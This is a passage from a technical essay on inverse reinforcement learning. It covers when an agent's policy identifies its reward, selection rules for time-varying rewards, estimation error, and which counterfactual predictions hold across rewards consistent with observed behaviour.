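Suppose the reward is time-homogeneous and the terminal reward is zero. Moving the unknowns in the inversion formula to the left side gives

f(s,a) - v_t(s) + γE[v_{t+1}(s') | s,a] = λ log π_t(a|s), with v_T = 0.

There is one such equation for each time, state and action. Together they have the form Φx = ξ, where x lists the |S||A| rewards and then the T|S| soft values. The matrix Φ depends only on the environment, and ξ depends only on the policy. A known terminal reward adds known numbers to the right side.

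If the system has a solution, adding any x in the kernel of Φ, meaning any x with Φx = 0, gives another solution. Each such x consists of a change in the rewards and a change in the soft values that together leave the observed policy the same.

In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab and colleagues use the kernel to test for strong identifiability, which means that the policy determines the reward up to a constant. The test has four steps.

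1. Find the reachable pairs of time and state, and delete the rows of Φ that belong to other pairs.
2. Compute a basis for the kernel of the remaining matrix.
3. Keep the reward entries of each basis vector and discard the soft values.
4. Find the dimension of the space that these shortened vectors span.

The dimension is at least one, because adding a constant to every reward never changes the policy when the number of decisions is fixed. The environment is strongly identifiable exactly when the dimension is one.

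The A/B agent with two decisions shows why the third step is necessary. Let γ = 1 and suppose the agent always starts in A. There are eight unknowns, and the first step leaves six equations. Write u for a change in the rewards and k for a change in the soft values, with u(AB) for the move from A to B. At t = 1, the equations say that u equals k_1(A) for both moves from A and k_1(B) for both moves from B. At t = 0, they say

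u(AA) = k_0(A) - k_1(A) and u(AB) = k_0(A) - k_1(B).

Since u(AA) = u(AB), k_1(A) and k_1(B) must be equal. All four rewards therefore change by the same constant c, and k_0(A) is 2c. But k_0(B) appears in none of the six equations and can take any value, so the kernel has two dimensions, only one of which involves the rewards.

Each unreachable pair adds one idle soft value of this kind, so an observer who skipped the third step would mistake an identifiable environment for an ambiguous one. Skipping the first step can make an ambiguous environment seem identifiable. In the three-state example, where the agent starts in A and makes four decisions, the test should return two because the observer cannot detect a bonus for every visit to A. If the observer kept all 24 equations instead of the 16 for reachable pairs, it would return one.

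For the five-by-five grid, Φ has at most 1,500 rows and 475 columns. Cao and colleagues' full action-rank condition concerns sequences of actions, and with four actions there are 4^15 of these, more than a billion. Doubling the horizon squares the number of sequences, but it only doubles the number of rows and nearly doubles the number of columns, so ordinary elimination takes at most about eight times as long. The rank test therefore takes polynomial time, while directly checking the earlier condition takes exponential time.

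The test gives only a yes-or-no result. An environment can pass even if the agent has very little influence over some bonus, and then a small error in the estimated policy can produce a large error in the inferred reward. The singular values of the matrix can help detect this problem, because a very small one means that some change in the unknowns has almost no effect on the policy.

### Agents with several possible starting states

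Weak identifiability lets the observer compare paths that start in the same state. For cases where the agent can start in more than one state, Shehab and colleagues define a stronger property, almost-strong identifiability, which also allows comparisons between paths with different starts. It requires that the total rewards given by any two reward functions with the same policy differ by the same constant on every possible path from any starting state. The rewards for single steps may still be ambiguous.

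An environment can have one of the two properties without the other. Consider a checkerboard where the agent cannot influence when it visits black squares. Suppose it sometimes starts on black and sometimes on white, and let γ = 1. With six decisions, a bonus of 1 for each step begun on black adds 3 to every path. With seven decisions, it adds 4 to paths that start on black and 3 to the others. The bonus does not change the policy, so with seven decisions the environment is not almost-strongly identifiable.

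The property holds exactly when each basis vector from the third step of the rank test, treated as a reward, has the same total on all possible paths. Shehab and colleagues check the paths one at a time, which avoids storing a huge matrix but can take exponentially long if no path fails. A backward recursion is faster. For each basis vector, it finds the largest and smallest totals from every starting state, and the property requires these to be all equal.

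### Which grids are identifiable

Shehab and colleagues applied the rank test to the five-by-five grids from the earlier examples and to one with a blocked strip.

| Version of the grid | Dimension | What the policy leaves undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| All moves possible | 1 | A constant |
| No chance of staying in place | More than 1 | Also how black squares compare with white ones |
| A strip that the agent can leave but not re-enter, starting inside | More than 1 | Also rewards in the strip |
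| A wall beside the left column, starting at the bottom | More than 1 | Also rewards in that column |
| The same wall, with rewards based on distances to two landmarks | 0 or 1, depending on the layout | Nothing, or a constant |

The first version may be close to the limit of what an observer can use. The observer can compare black squares with white ones only because the agent sometimes stays in place, which it does on about one move in fifty in the middle of the grid.

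A blocked strip does not have to cause ambiguity. If the agent could choose how long to stay in the strip, its choices would show whether being there was rewarding.

Known features help because they reduce the number of unknowns. In the last row, two weights replace the 100 unknown rewards. If no combination of the features can explain the policy, the system has no solution, so the observer can sometimes find out that the features are wrong.

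### Choosing the reward with the fewest changes

If the reward may change at every step and the terminal reward is known, the set has at least T|S| dimensions. Every reward in the set fits the policy equally well, so the observer needs a selection rule to report a single one, and that rule is an added assumption about the agent.

Shehab and colleagues (2025) propose choosing a time-varying reward that changes as few times as possible. They appeal to Occam's razor, and many people keep the same goal for a while before taking up another. A greedy algorithm solves this problem exactly, although minimizing the number of nonzero changes is often hard in other problems.

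1. Start at the end, with τ = T and the soft value at τ set to zero.
2. Find the earliest time j such that one constant reward explains the policy at all times from j to τ - 1, given the soft value at τ.
3. Record that reward and the soft values it implies. If j is above zero, mark a change at j, set τ = j and return to the second step.

The second step solves a linear system for each candidate j. Since a reward that explains a long interval also explains any shorter interval with the same end, the algorithm can find j by bisection. If the reward changes k times, the algorithm solves on the order of k log T systems.

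The algorithm is optimal only if the soft value at the end of an interval does not affect whether a constant reward can explain the interval. A constant reward for the later steps may be compatible with many soft values at τ, and the algorithm chooses one of them. If this choice could make the next interval shorter, the algorithm might return more changes than necessary.

In the August 2025 version of their paper, Shehab and colleagues support this claim with the flawed proof mentioned earlier, which alters only the last reward in the interval. They kept the proof in the final conference version.

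A static potential repairs it. Suppose a constant reward f, with soft values v_t, explains an interval whose end value is w, and we want to change the end value to w'. Let k(s) = w'(s) - w(s), and set

f'(s,a) = f(s,a) + k(s) - γE[k(s') | s,a]

v'_t(s) = v_t(s) + k(s)

at every step of the interval, including its end. As with other potentials, the new terms cancel, so the policy stays the same. The end value is now w', and f' is constant over time because f and k are. The rest of the optimality proof then works. Any rival solution with fewer changes would need a constant reward on an interval that the algorithm had found impossible to explain.

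The repair relies on constant dynamics. When the dynamics change, as in the slippery-floor example, whether a constant reward fits may depend on the end value, so the greedy algorithm could return more reward changes than necessary.

Even when the number of changes is right, more than one reward may explain the agent's policy. Suppose the A/B agent makes three decisions, with λ = γ = 1 and no terminal reward. From either state, it moves to B with probability 0.5 at t = 0 and 0.73 at t = 1 and t = 2. No constant reward explains this policy, but two quite different rewards that each change once do.

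| Time | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 1 | 1 for moving to B | 0 |
| t = 2 | 1 for moving to B | 1 for starting in B, plus 1 for moving to B |

Under the first reward, moving to B is rewarded from t = 1. Under the second, the agent moves to B at t = 1 only because being there is rewarded at the next step. The greedy algorithm puts the change at t = 1 because it extends each interval as far back as it can. In general, it places changes at the earliest times compatible with the minimum number of changes, so a reported time may be too early.

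Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on the simulated agents described earlier, whose rewards changed five times. The first reward had entries between 0 and 1, and each change added random amounts whose upper limit ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. They scored the inferred intervals with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two divisions of the time steps agree on whether a pair of steps belongs together. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and random divisions score 0 on average. The mean score was 0.393 with 200,000 recorded trajectories, 0.726 with 1 million, 0.968 with 4 million and 1.000 with 8 million. The algorithm also scored 1.000 when it had the exact policy.

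### Choosing the reward with the fewest features

A thirsty animal may care less about water with every sip, so its reward changes a little at each step even though it never acquires a new goal. For gradual changes like this, Shehab and colleagues propose a second rule. They put the rewards into a matrix with one row for each state and action and one column for each time step, and choose the lowest-rank matrix that fits the observed policy. If the rank is two, every column is a weighted sum of the same two features, and only the weights change over time. The observer does not need to know the features beforehand.

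Minimizing rank is hard, so they instead minimize the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This makes the problem convex, but it also changes the assumption, because the nuclear norm depends on the size of the rewards as well as on the number of features. Both rewards in the three-decision table have rank one, so minimizing rank does not distinguish them. Their nuclear norms are 2 and 2.45, so minimizing the nuclear norm selects the first over the second. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the first reward's values at t = 1 and t = 2 lowers its norm further, to 1.41. The agent then appears to dislike moving to A, although its choices don't support that reading over the other.

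*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) makes stronger assumptions in order to need less data. It also describes the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, called goal maps, but these depend only on the state. Each weight follows a Gaussian random walk, changing by a small random amount at each step. The fitting procedure alternates between improving the maps and improving the weights, and penalizes weights that change quickly.

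For a grid with 25 cells, 50 time steps and two maps, this model has 150 parameters, while an unrestricted reward with five actions has 6,250 entries. This difference helps explain why Ashwood and colleagues could recover simulated goal maps from 200 trajectories, 160 of which they used for fitting, while the fewest-changes algorithm needed millions of trajectories to identify correctly when the changes occurred.

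Their model also makes a different assumption about planning. It computes action values at time t from

Q_t(s,a) = f_t(s) + γE[log Σ_b exp(Q_t(s',b)) | s,a].

The same Q_t appears on both sides, whereas the recursion for a soft-optimal agent has Q_{t+1} on the right. The modeled animal therefore acts at each moment as if its current reward would last forever. A mouse that foresees being tired may set off for home before home is attractive, and fitting this model would lead us to infer that home was already attractive.

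Ashwood and colleagues applied the model to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes. Ten of the mice had gone without water, and another ten had free access to it. For the first group, the model recovered one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at home. The water port was more rewarding at first, but home became more rewarding after about six seconds. For the second group, the model replaced the water map with an "explore" map that had rewards at many nodes and a low reward at home.

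The model predicted held-out trajectories much better than two methods with fixed rewards. This is good evidence that the mice's behaviour changed during a trip, but weaker evidence that their preferences changed, because a mouse with fixed preferences and a terminal reward for being at home would also head home more often as the end approached. Ashwood and colleagues also selected about 200 similar trajectories for each group, so the results describe a common kind of trip, not everything the mice did.

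Later work on animals makes other assumptions. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that abrupt switches between goals explain animal behaviour better than smooth drift. Abrupt switching is closer to the fewest-changes rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) also lets decisions depend on what the animal did earlier. If history matters, the animal's current location is not a complete state, and an apparent change of goal may be a response to something that happened before.

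### Testing the chosen reward in a new environment

Every reward in the set is consistent with the original policy, so that policy can't be used to tell which selection rule is better. Shehab and colleagues therefore compared several methods in new environments. They simulated an agent whose weights on home and water rewards followed a random walk, and learned its reward in an open grid. They then computed the policy that the learned reward would produce in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky cells, where the agent stayed put with probability 0.8 whatever it tried. The table shows how well each policy predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward, measured by log-likelihood (closer to zero is better).

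| Source of the policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | -1.250 | -1.222 |
| Fewest-features reward | -1.252 | -1.244 |
| Ashwood and colleagues' method | -1.355 | -1.278 |
| Constant reward, given the true features | -1.324 | -1.328 |
| Policy from the open grid, without changes | -1.285 | -1.302 |

The fewest-features reward came close to the best possible score in both grids. In the grid with barriers, the other two learned rewards did worse than reusing the old policy, so a wrong reward can be less useful than no reward.

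The comparison favours the fewest-features rule in some ways. The true reward had exactly two features, which is the kind of structure that a search for low rank should find. Ashwood and colleagues' model correctly assumes that the weights drift, but it also assumes that the agent does not foresee the drift, and the simulated agent did. When comparing the recovered features, Shehab and colleagues also gave that model far fewer trajectories because it could not handle as many, though this was still five times as many as Ashwood and colleagues had used. The experiment shows that the fewest-features rule works well when its assumption is true, but it does not test an agent with many changing goals.

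### Choosing the smallest reward

A different rule is to choose the reward with the smallest average square. Belomestny and colleagues study it on an infinite horizon with a discount factor below 1 and a policy that stays the same over time. They weight each state and action by how often it occurs in the long run under the agent's policy, and choose the potential that minimizes the weighted average of

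(λ log π(a|s) + v(s) - γE[v(s') | s,a])².

The unique solution is the part of λ log π that no shaping term can remove. Belomestny and colleagues describe it as a standard representative of the set and do not claim that it is what the agent wants.

Applying the same idea to a finite horizon shows why that distinction matters. The original A/B agent's policy fits both a reward of 1 for each step begun in B and a reward of 1 for moving to B at t = 0. Minimizing the expected sum of squares over the two steps divides the credit equally between them. Moving to B at t = 0 gives 0.5 more than moving to A, and being in B at t = 1 gives 0.5 more than being in A.

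To see why, let w be how much more reward the agent gets for being in B than for being in A at t = 1. To match the policy, moving to B at t = 0 must then give 1 - w more than moving to A. With the best choice of constants, the expected sum of squares is proportional to w² + (1 - w)², which is smallest at w = 0.5. Squaring penalizes one large reward more than two small ones, so the rule spreads rewards over time whether or not the agent has two motives. The fewest-changes rule instead gives a reward of 1 for each step begun in B, plus an arbitrary constant.

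### Errors from a limited number of trajectories

All these methods need an estimate of the policy. The simplest estimate is how often the agent takes each action in each state at each time. The inversion formula takes the logarithm of this estimate, which makes the errors largest for rare actions. A small error e in a probability π changes its logarithm by about e/π, so the same absolute error changes the logarithm about 50 times as much when π is 0.01 as when it is 0.5.

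Counts for rare actions have smaller absolute errors, which partly offsets this effect. After n visits to a state, the typical error in log π is about √((1-π)/(nπ)). With 1,000 visits, this is 0.03 for an action with probability 0.5 and 0.31 for one with probability 0.01. With 100 visits, the observer has a 37% chance of never seeing the rarer action, in which case its estimated probability is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity.

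Shehab and colleagues give a bound that allows for these errors. If α is a lower bound on the probability of an action, then with confidence δ the error in its log-probability is at most

ε/(α - ε), where ε = √(log(2/(1-δ))/(2n)),

provided that ε is below α. They use this bound to replace each equation in the linear system with a range, and accept any reward that stays within all the ranges.

The scores are poor with less data because the ranges are wide. Shehab and colleagues set δ to 0.9999. If 200,000 trajectories were spread evenly over 25 cells, each cell would have 8,000 visits at each time step. The range would then be ±0.14 for an action with probability 0.2 and ±0.99 for one with probability 0.05, while the true rewards changed by at most 0.4. With 8 million trajectories, the ranges would shrink to ±0.02 and ±0.09.

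If the true reward stays within all the ranges, the minimum number of changes cannot exceed the true number. But the confidence level applies to each range separately. With 6,250 ranges, a union bound guarantees only a 37.5% chance that all of them hold, although such bounds are normally cautious and the real chance is higher.

Belomestny and colleagues' guarantee is much less sensitive to rare actions, because the minimum action probability appears only inside logarithms in their bound on the average squared error of the smallest reward. They weight errors by how often the agent takes each action, so a large error for a rare action adds little to the average. The guarantee covers data from one long run of an agent without a deadline, so it does not apply directly to a finite-horizon policy, which changes at each step.

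The error falls more slowly when there are more state variables. If the action values are functions of d variables with smoothness β, the squared error falls roughly as N^{-2β/(2β+d)}, where N is the number of recorded steps. With β = 2, this is N^{-0.67} for two variables and N^{-0.29} for ten. Belomestny and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this exponent, even if the observer already knows which potential to use.

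For finite horizons, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove faster convergence by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of known features. With n independent trajectories, both the squared error in the weights and the excess divergence between the real and predicted trajectories fall as 1/n. Earlier bounds for inverse reinforcement learning fell as 1/√n, so reducing them tenfold required 100 times as much data instead of ten times as much. The result holds even if the agent does not visit every state. If no combination of the features fits the agent exactly, the estimate approaches the combination that fits best.

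These rates apply only to combinations of weights that the policy can reveal, and the error measure gives less importance to combinations that have little effect on behaviour. In the earlier example where the A/B agent receives θ for each step begun in B, the observer estimates θ from the log odds of the first move. If p is the probability of moving to B, the typical error from n trajectories is 1/√(np(1-p)). With 1,000 trajectories, this is 0.07 when θ = 1. It rises to 0.39 when θ = 5, because the agent then moves to A less than 1% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure multiplies the squared error by p(1-p), so the expected error is about 1/n in both cases.

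## Which predictions hold for every reward in the class

Observers often want to know the reward to predict what the agent will do when something changes, a prediction economists call a counterfactual. If every reward in the equivalence class gives the same prediction, the observer can use any of them. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, turns this into a general test for economic models. Researchers can answer a question from a model and its data only if the answer is the same throughout each equivalence class. If the answer varies within a class, any single number they report depends on the convention they used to pick a reward.

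### Adding a known amount to the reward

Suppose someone adds a known amount δ_t(s,a) to the running reward, and the dynamics and terminal reward stay the same. For any two rewards f and f' in the class,

(f'_t + δ_t) - (f_t + δ_t) = f'_t - f_t = h_t(s) - γE[h_{t+1}(s') | s,a], with h_T = 0.

The new rewards still differ by a shaping term, so they produce the same new policy. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit Aguirregabiria with proving this in 2010 for finite horizons and two actions.

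The observer can therefore make exact predictions with a reward that nobody would believe describes the agent's aims. In the example of the untrained worker with three decisions, suppose the government pays a grant of 1 for training.

| Grant | Probability of training at the first decision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| At the first decision only | 0.90 |
| At all three decisions | 0.80 |

The true reward and the myopic reward log π_t(a|s) both give these numbers. The permanent grant has less effect on her first decision because she can still collect it if she trains later.

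This also explains why Arcidiacono and Miller found that a short panel is enough to predict responses to temporary payoff changes. An observer who sees only her first decision does not know V_1, but a grant that ends before t = 1 leaves V_1 unchanged, so any guess at V_1 gives the right prediction. The permanent grant raises the soft value of being untrained at t = 1 by 0.79. The observer cannot infer this increase from her first decision, and would predict 0.90 if they ignored it.

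The worker's gain from a grant is also the same under every reward in the class, because h_t(s) shifts her soft value equally before and after the change. The temporary grant is worth 0.84 to her. The percentage gain varies, however. It is 15% under her true reward, 2% if every payment is 10 higher, and undefined under the myopic reward, where her original soft value is zero. Gao compares this to temperature, where a rise from 1°C to 11°C is 1,000% in Celsius but less than 4% in kelvins.

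### Changes whose size depends on the reward

The observer must be able to state the added amount without first estimating the reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides whether to enter a market. They compare a subsidy of 0.9 with a subsidy of 10% of the entry cost, which are equal for this firm because its true entry cost is 9. When demand is low, the firm enters 73.0% of the time without a subsidy.

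| | Entry cost | Entry with a subsidy of 0.9 | Entry with a subsidy of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 9 | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Assuming a scrap value of zero | -0.5 | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| Assuming a fixed cost of zero | 113.5 | 80.3% | 99.8% |

If the researcher assumes a scrap value of zero, the inferred entry cost is negative, so the 10% subsidy becomes a tax.

The same thing happened with their data on American farmland. The version with some switching costs set to zero and the version with land prices both gave a long-run elasticity of cropland with respect to crop returns of 0.57. To imitate a fertilizer tax, they then raised the cost of replanting by a tenth of the estimated benefit of resting the land for a year. The version with zeros predicted 32% more cropland, and the version with land prices predicted 16% less. With the zeros, resting the land appeared to have no benefit on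 average, so the tax acted as a subsidy in that version.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider changes that are linear in the reward. They prove that, apart from known additions, the only ones safe in every environment are multiplying all rewards by the same number and adding the same constant everywhere. They assume an infinite horizon, but these changes are also safe on a fixed horizon with a terminal reward of zero. Doubling every reward, for example, doubles the potential, which is still zero at the end.

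Every reward in the class also gives the same predictions after an action is removed, provided the remaining actions have the same effects as before. The predictions usually differ when an action is added. Suppose the worker could take a holiday that pays 0 and leaves her untrained. Under her true reward, this is worse than working, which pays 1. But under the myopic reward, every existing payment is negative, so the holiday is the best-paid option. All rewards in the class give the same predictions about a new action only if it combines existing ones, such as tossing a coin to decide between work and training.

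### When the dynamics change

If the transition probabilities change from P to P', the old shaping terms no longer cancel. Write E' for an average under P'. The difference between two rewards in the class is then

f'_t - f_t = (h_t(s) - γE'[h_{t+1} | s,a]) + γ(E'[h_{t+1} | s,a] - E[h_{t+1} | s,a]).

The first part is a shaping term under the new dynamics and doesn't affect the policy. The rest, γ(P'-P)h_{t+1}, acts like an extra reward for some actions.

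In the A/B example with a prize of 1 for ending in B, an observer who assumed no prize inferred a reward of 1 for entering B and a penalty of 1 for leaving it. The potential was -1 in B and 0 in A. If moves now fail half the time and leave the agent where it was, an agent in A that tries to move at the last step has a 0.5 chance of the prize, so it tries with probability 0.622. If the observer treats the inferred reward as a reward for the action, the attempt still earns 1 and the predicted probability is 0.731. The error in the log odds is (0.5 - 1) × (-1) = 0.5, in agreement with the formula.

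If the observer instead takes it to be a reward for arrival, the attempt earns 0.5 on average and the prediction is 0.622, which is correct. This version is right at every step and under any dynamics because it gives γg(s_{t+1}) - g(s_t) for each move, and the discounted sum of these rewards along any path is γ^T g(s_T) - g(s_0), the discounted prize minus a term the agent cannot affect. A reward for the action matches this only on average, and only under the dynamics in which the observer inferred it. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term "disentangled", from Fu and co-authors, for a reward that gives the same optimal policy as the true one under every set of dynamics considered.

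We cannot tell from the original record which version to use. Every attempt to enter B succeeded, so the agent arrived there whenever it tried. If the agent were rewarded for trying, 0.731 would be correct.

There are cases where the extra term does no harm:

- If the observer knows the terminal reward and only the last move's dynamics change, the term is zero because h_T is zero.
- If the dynamics change only for variables that the potential does not depend on, the term is also zero. In the simulated market, all three versions of the firm's costs correctly predict the effect of a change in how demand evolves, because the uncertain costs do not depend on demand.
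- If the dynamics change only slightly, the term is small. When moves in the A/B example fail 1% of the time, the error in the log odds at the last step is 0.01.

Suppose the reward is fully flexible, the terminal reward is known, and the agent makes two decisions. Its first move under new dynamics can be predicted only if the change in next-state probabilities is the same for every action. Few real changes meet this condition. The 2021 survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports that when firms compete, even the effects of known additions to profits cannot be safely predicted, because each firm's rivals are part of its environment and their behaviour changes too.

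Arcidiacono and Miller reach a similar conclusion for short panels. An observer generally cannot identify responses to new transition probabilities unless the model has what they call single-action finite dependence and the observer knows the payoffs of the actions that establish it. Replacing the engine in the bus example seems to be such an action. Suppose that, at t = 0 only, a new engine that the manager keeps has a 50% chance of staying new. An observer who knows that replacement costs the same for every engine can infer from the policy at t = 1 that a new engine is worth 0.69 more than a worn one. The 50% chance raises the log odds of keeping the new engine by half that, 0.35, so the probability of replacing it falls from 0.213 to 0.161. An observer who wrongly believed that replacing a worn engine cost 1 more would fit the same record but predict 0.104.

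The observer needs to know the reward up to a constant to predict behaviour exactly under a broad range of dynamics. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) restates this result for infinite horizons and shows that observing two environments may not be enough in practice. In its example, the agent has no influence over its next state in one environment and almost none in the other. The pair passes the rank test of Rolland and colleagues, yet a reward with the opposite sign fits both policies almost perfectly. This reversed reward leads to very poor choices in a third environment, where actions matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how much the environments differ instead of checking only whether they differ.

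### A longer or shorter horizon

If the observer allows the reward to change at every step, the record contains no information about the rewards for steps added to the horizon. Rewards that fit the same policy can also predict different behavior when the horizon is shortened. The original A/B agent made two decisions, and its policy fitted both a reward of 1 for each step begun in B and a reward of 1 for moving to B at t = 0. If the agent learns that it will make only one decision, it moves to B with probability 0.5 under the first reward and 0.731 under the second.

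More predictions hold for every reward in the class when the reward is time-homogeneous. If the terminal reward is also known, the policy for a shorter horizon is the last part of the policy the observer already has. But rewards in the class can still give different policies for a longer horizon. In the three-state example, a bonus for visiting A doesn't affect the policy for four decisions but changes the policy for five.

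If the observer assumed the wrong terminal reward, extending the horizon in effect moves the true terminal reward to the new end. This is correct if the agent gets the prize for finishing in B, whenever that is. But suppose the prize is for being in B at time 2, perhaps because a concert starts then. If the agent gets a third decision after the concert, the predictions are wrong:

| Decision | True probability of moving to B | Prediction from the inferred reward |
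|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| t = 1 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| t = 2 | 0.500 | 0.731 |

The record with two decisions fits both kinds of prize.

### A new terminal reward

All rewards in the class give the same prediction when a known amount is added to the terminal reward, for the same reason as when one is added to the running reward. Both g and g' rise by the same amount, so h_T = g' - g does not change. An observer who knows the old terminal reward can also predict the response to any new one, because they know the difference between the two.

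If the observer doesn't know the old terminal reward, their prediction depends on how the change is described. The table gives the probability that the A/B agent moves to B at its last decision, on a dry floor, when the true prize is 1 and the observer believes it is 0.

| Change to the prize | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Doubled | 0.881 | 0.731 |
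| Abolished | 0.500 | 0.731 |

The observer believes the prize is zero, so they assume that doubling or abolishing it leaves the reward unchanged. If they learned instead that the agent had lost a prize of 1, they could subtract 1 from the terminal reward in B and correctly predict 0.5, despite having believed that there was no prize.

### Choosing a reward for a stated use

When rewards in the class give different predictions, the observer can report the range. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) cites work that does this by combining equality and inequality restrictions on payoffs. In the A/B example where moves fail half the time, suppose the observer knows only that the prize x is between 0 and 1. The immediate reward for trying to enter B is 1 - x, so the log odds of trying at the last step are (1 - x) +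 0.5x = 1 - 0.5x. The probability of trying is therefore between 0.622 and 0.731.

If the observer must give a single answer, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend first deciding what the answer will be used for. The observer specifies a loss for each possible answer under each possible reward, and picks the answer whose largest loss over the class is smallest. In the A/B example, if the loss is the error in the log odds, the best answer is 0.75, which is wrong by at most 0.25. An observer who picked an arbitrary prize could be wrong by 0.5.

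In an example from Lazzati and Metelli, Alice values three kinds of object on a road, and the task is to estimate how much more she likes one driving policy than another. Given six pieces of evidence about her preferences, the difference could be anywhere from -0.62 to 1.02. Using the midpoint, 0.20, as the estimate limits the error to 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward consistent with the evidence could give an error of up to 1.64. The true difference is 0.39. An error of 0.82 would still be large enough to give the estimate the wrong sign, and in such cases they advise collecting more evidence or accepting a weaker guarantee.

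Their method needs a bounded reward, which in their paper must lie between 0 and 1. The equivalence classes here are unbounded, because the observer can multiply a potential by any number. Without outside knowledge, the largest loss is often infinite.

An observer who can choose where to watch the agent can collect evidence suited to how the reward will be used. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study soft-optimal agents with a finite horizon and a reward that does not change over time and is a weighted sum of known features. Their method first watches the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the worst loss across these environments falls roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many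 there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. It ignores any part of the reward that affects behaviour in none of the available environments, so the inferred reward can still cause errors in other environments.

### Whether the reward itself is wanted

Kalouptsidi and colleagues argue that a researcher who wants to evaluate a policy doesn't need to know every payoff, only the response to that policy. Cao and colleagues conclude that valid predictions in a changed environment may require knowing the specific rewards that people face. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a pattern found under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

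The disagreement is mostly about how many changes the observer wants to prepare for. Any reward in the class is enough to predict the effect of one proposed grant, but predicting the effect of every possible change in the dynamics requires knowing the reward up to a constant. So even an observer who cares only about predictions has reason to recover the reward, especially when nobody can list the changes in advance.

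Even then, good predictions may not reveal what the agent wants. An agent that wants to end in B behaves the same under all dynamics as one that is rewarded for entering B and penalized for leaving it, as long as those rewards and penalties depend on the state the agent arrives in. Lazzati and Metelli's approach can take the observer further from the agent's aims, because the safest reward for planning may lie outside the set that fits the evidence. Suppose one candidate reward gives three actions the values 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. The safest single reward to plan with ranks the third action highest, which limits the loss to 0.5 whichever candidate is correct, but neither candidate ranks that action highest.

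The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. Suppose the worker's employer gives everyone the higher pension she had been training to get. An observer who thinks she enjoys training expects no change, but her probability of training at her last decision falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The observer could have avoided this mistake by reading her pension contract. Like the land prices in the farming study, the contract provides evidence about payoffs that cannot be found in her choices.
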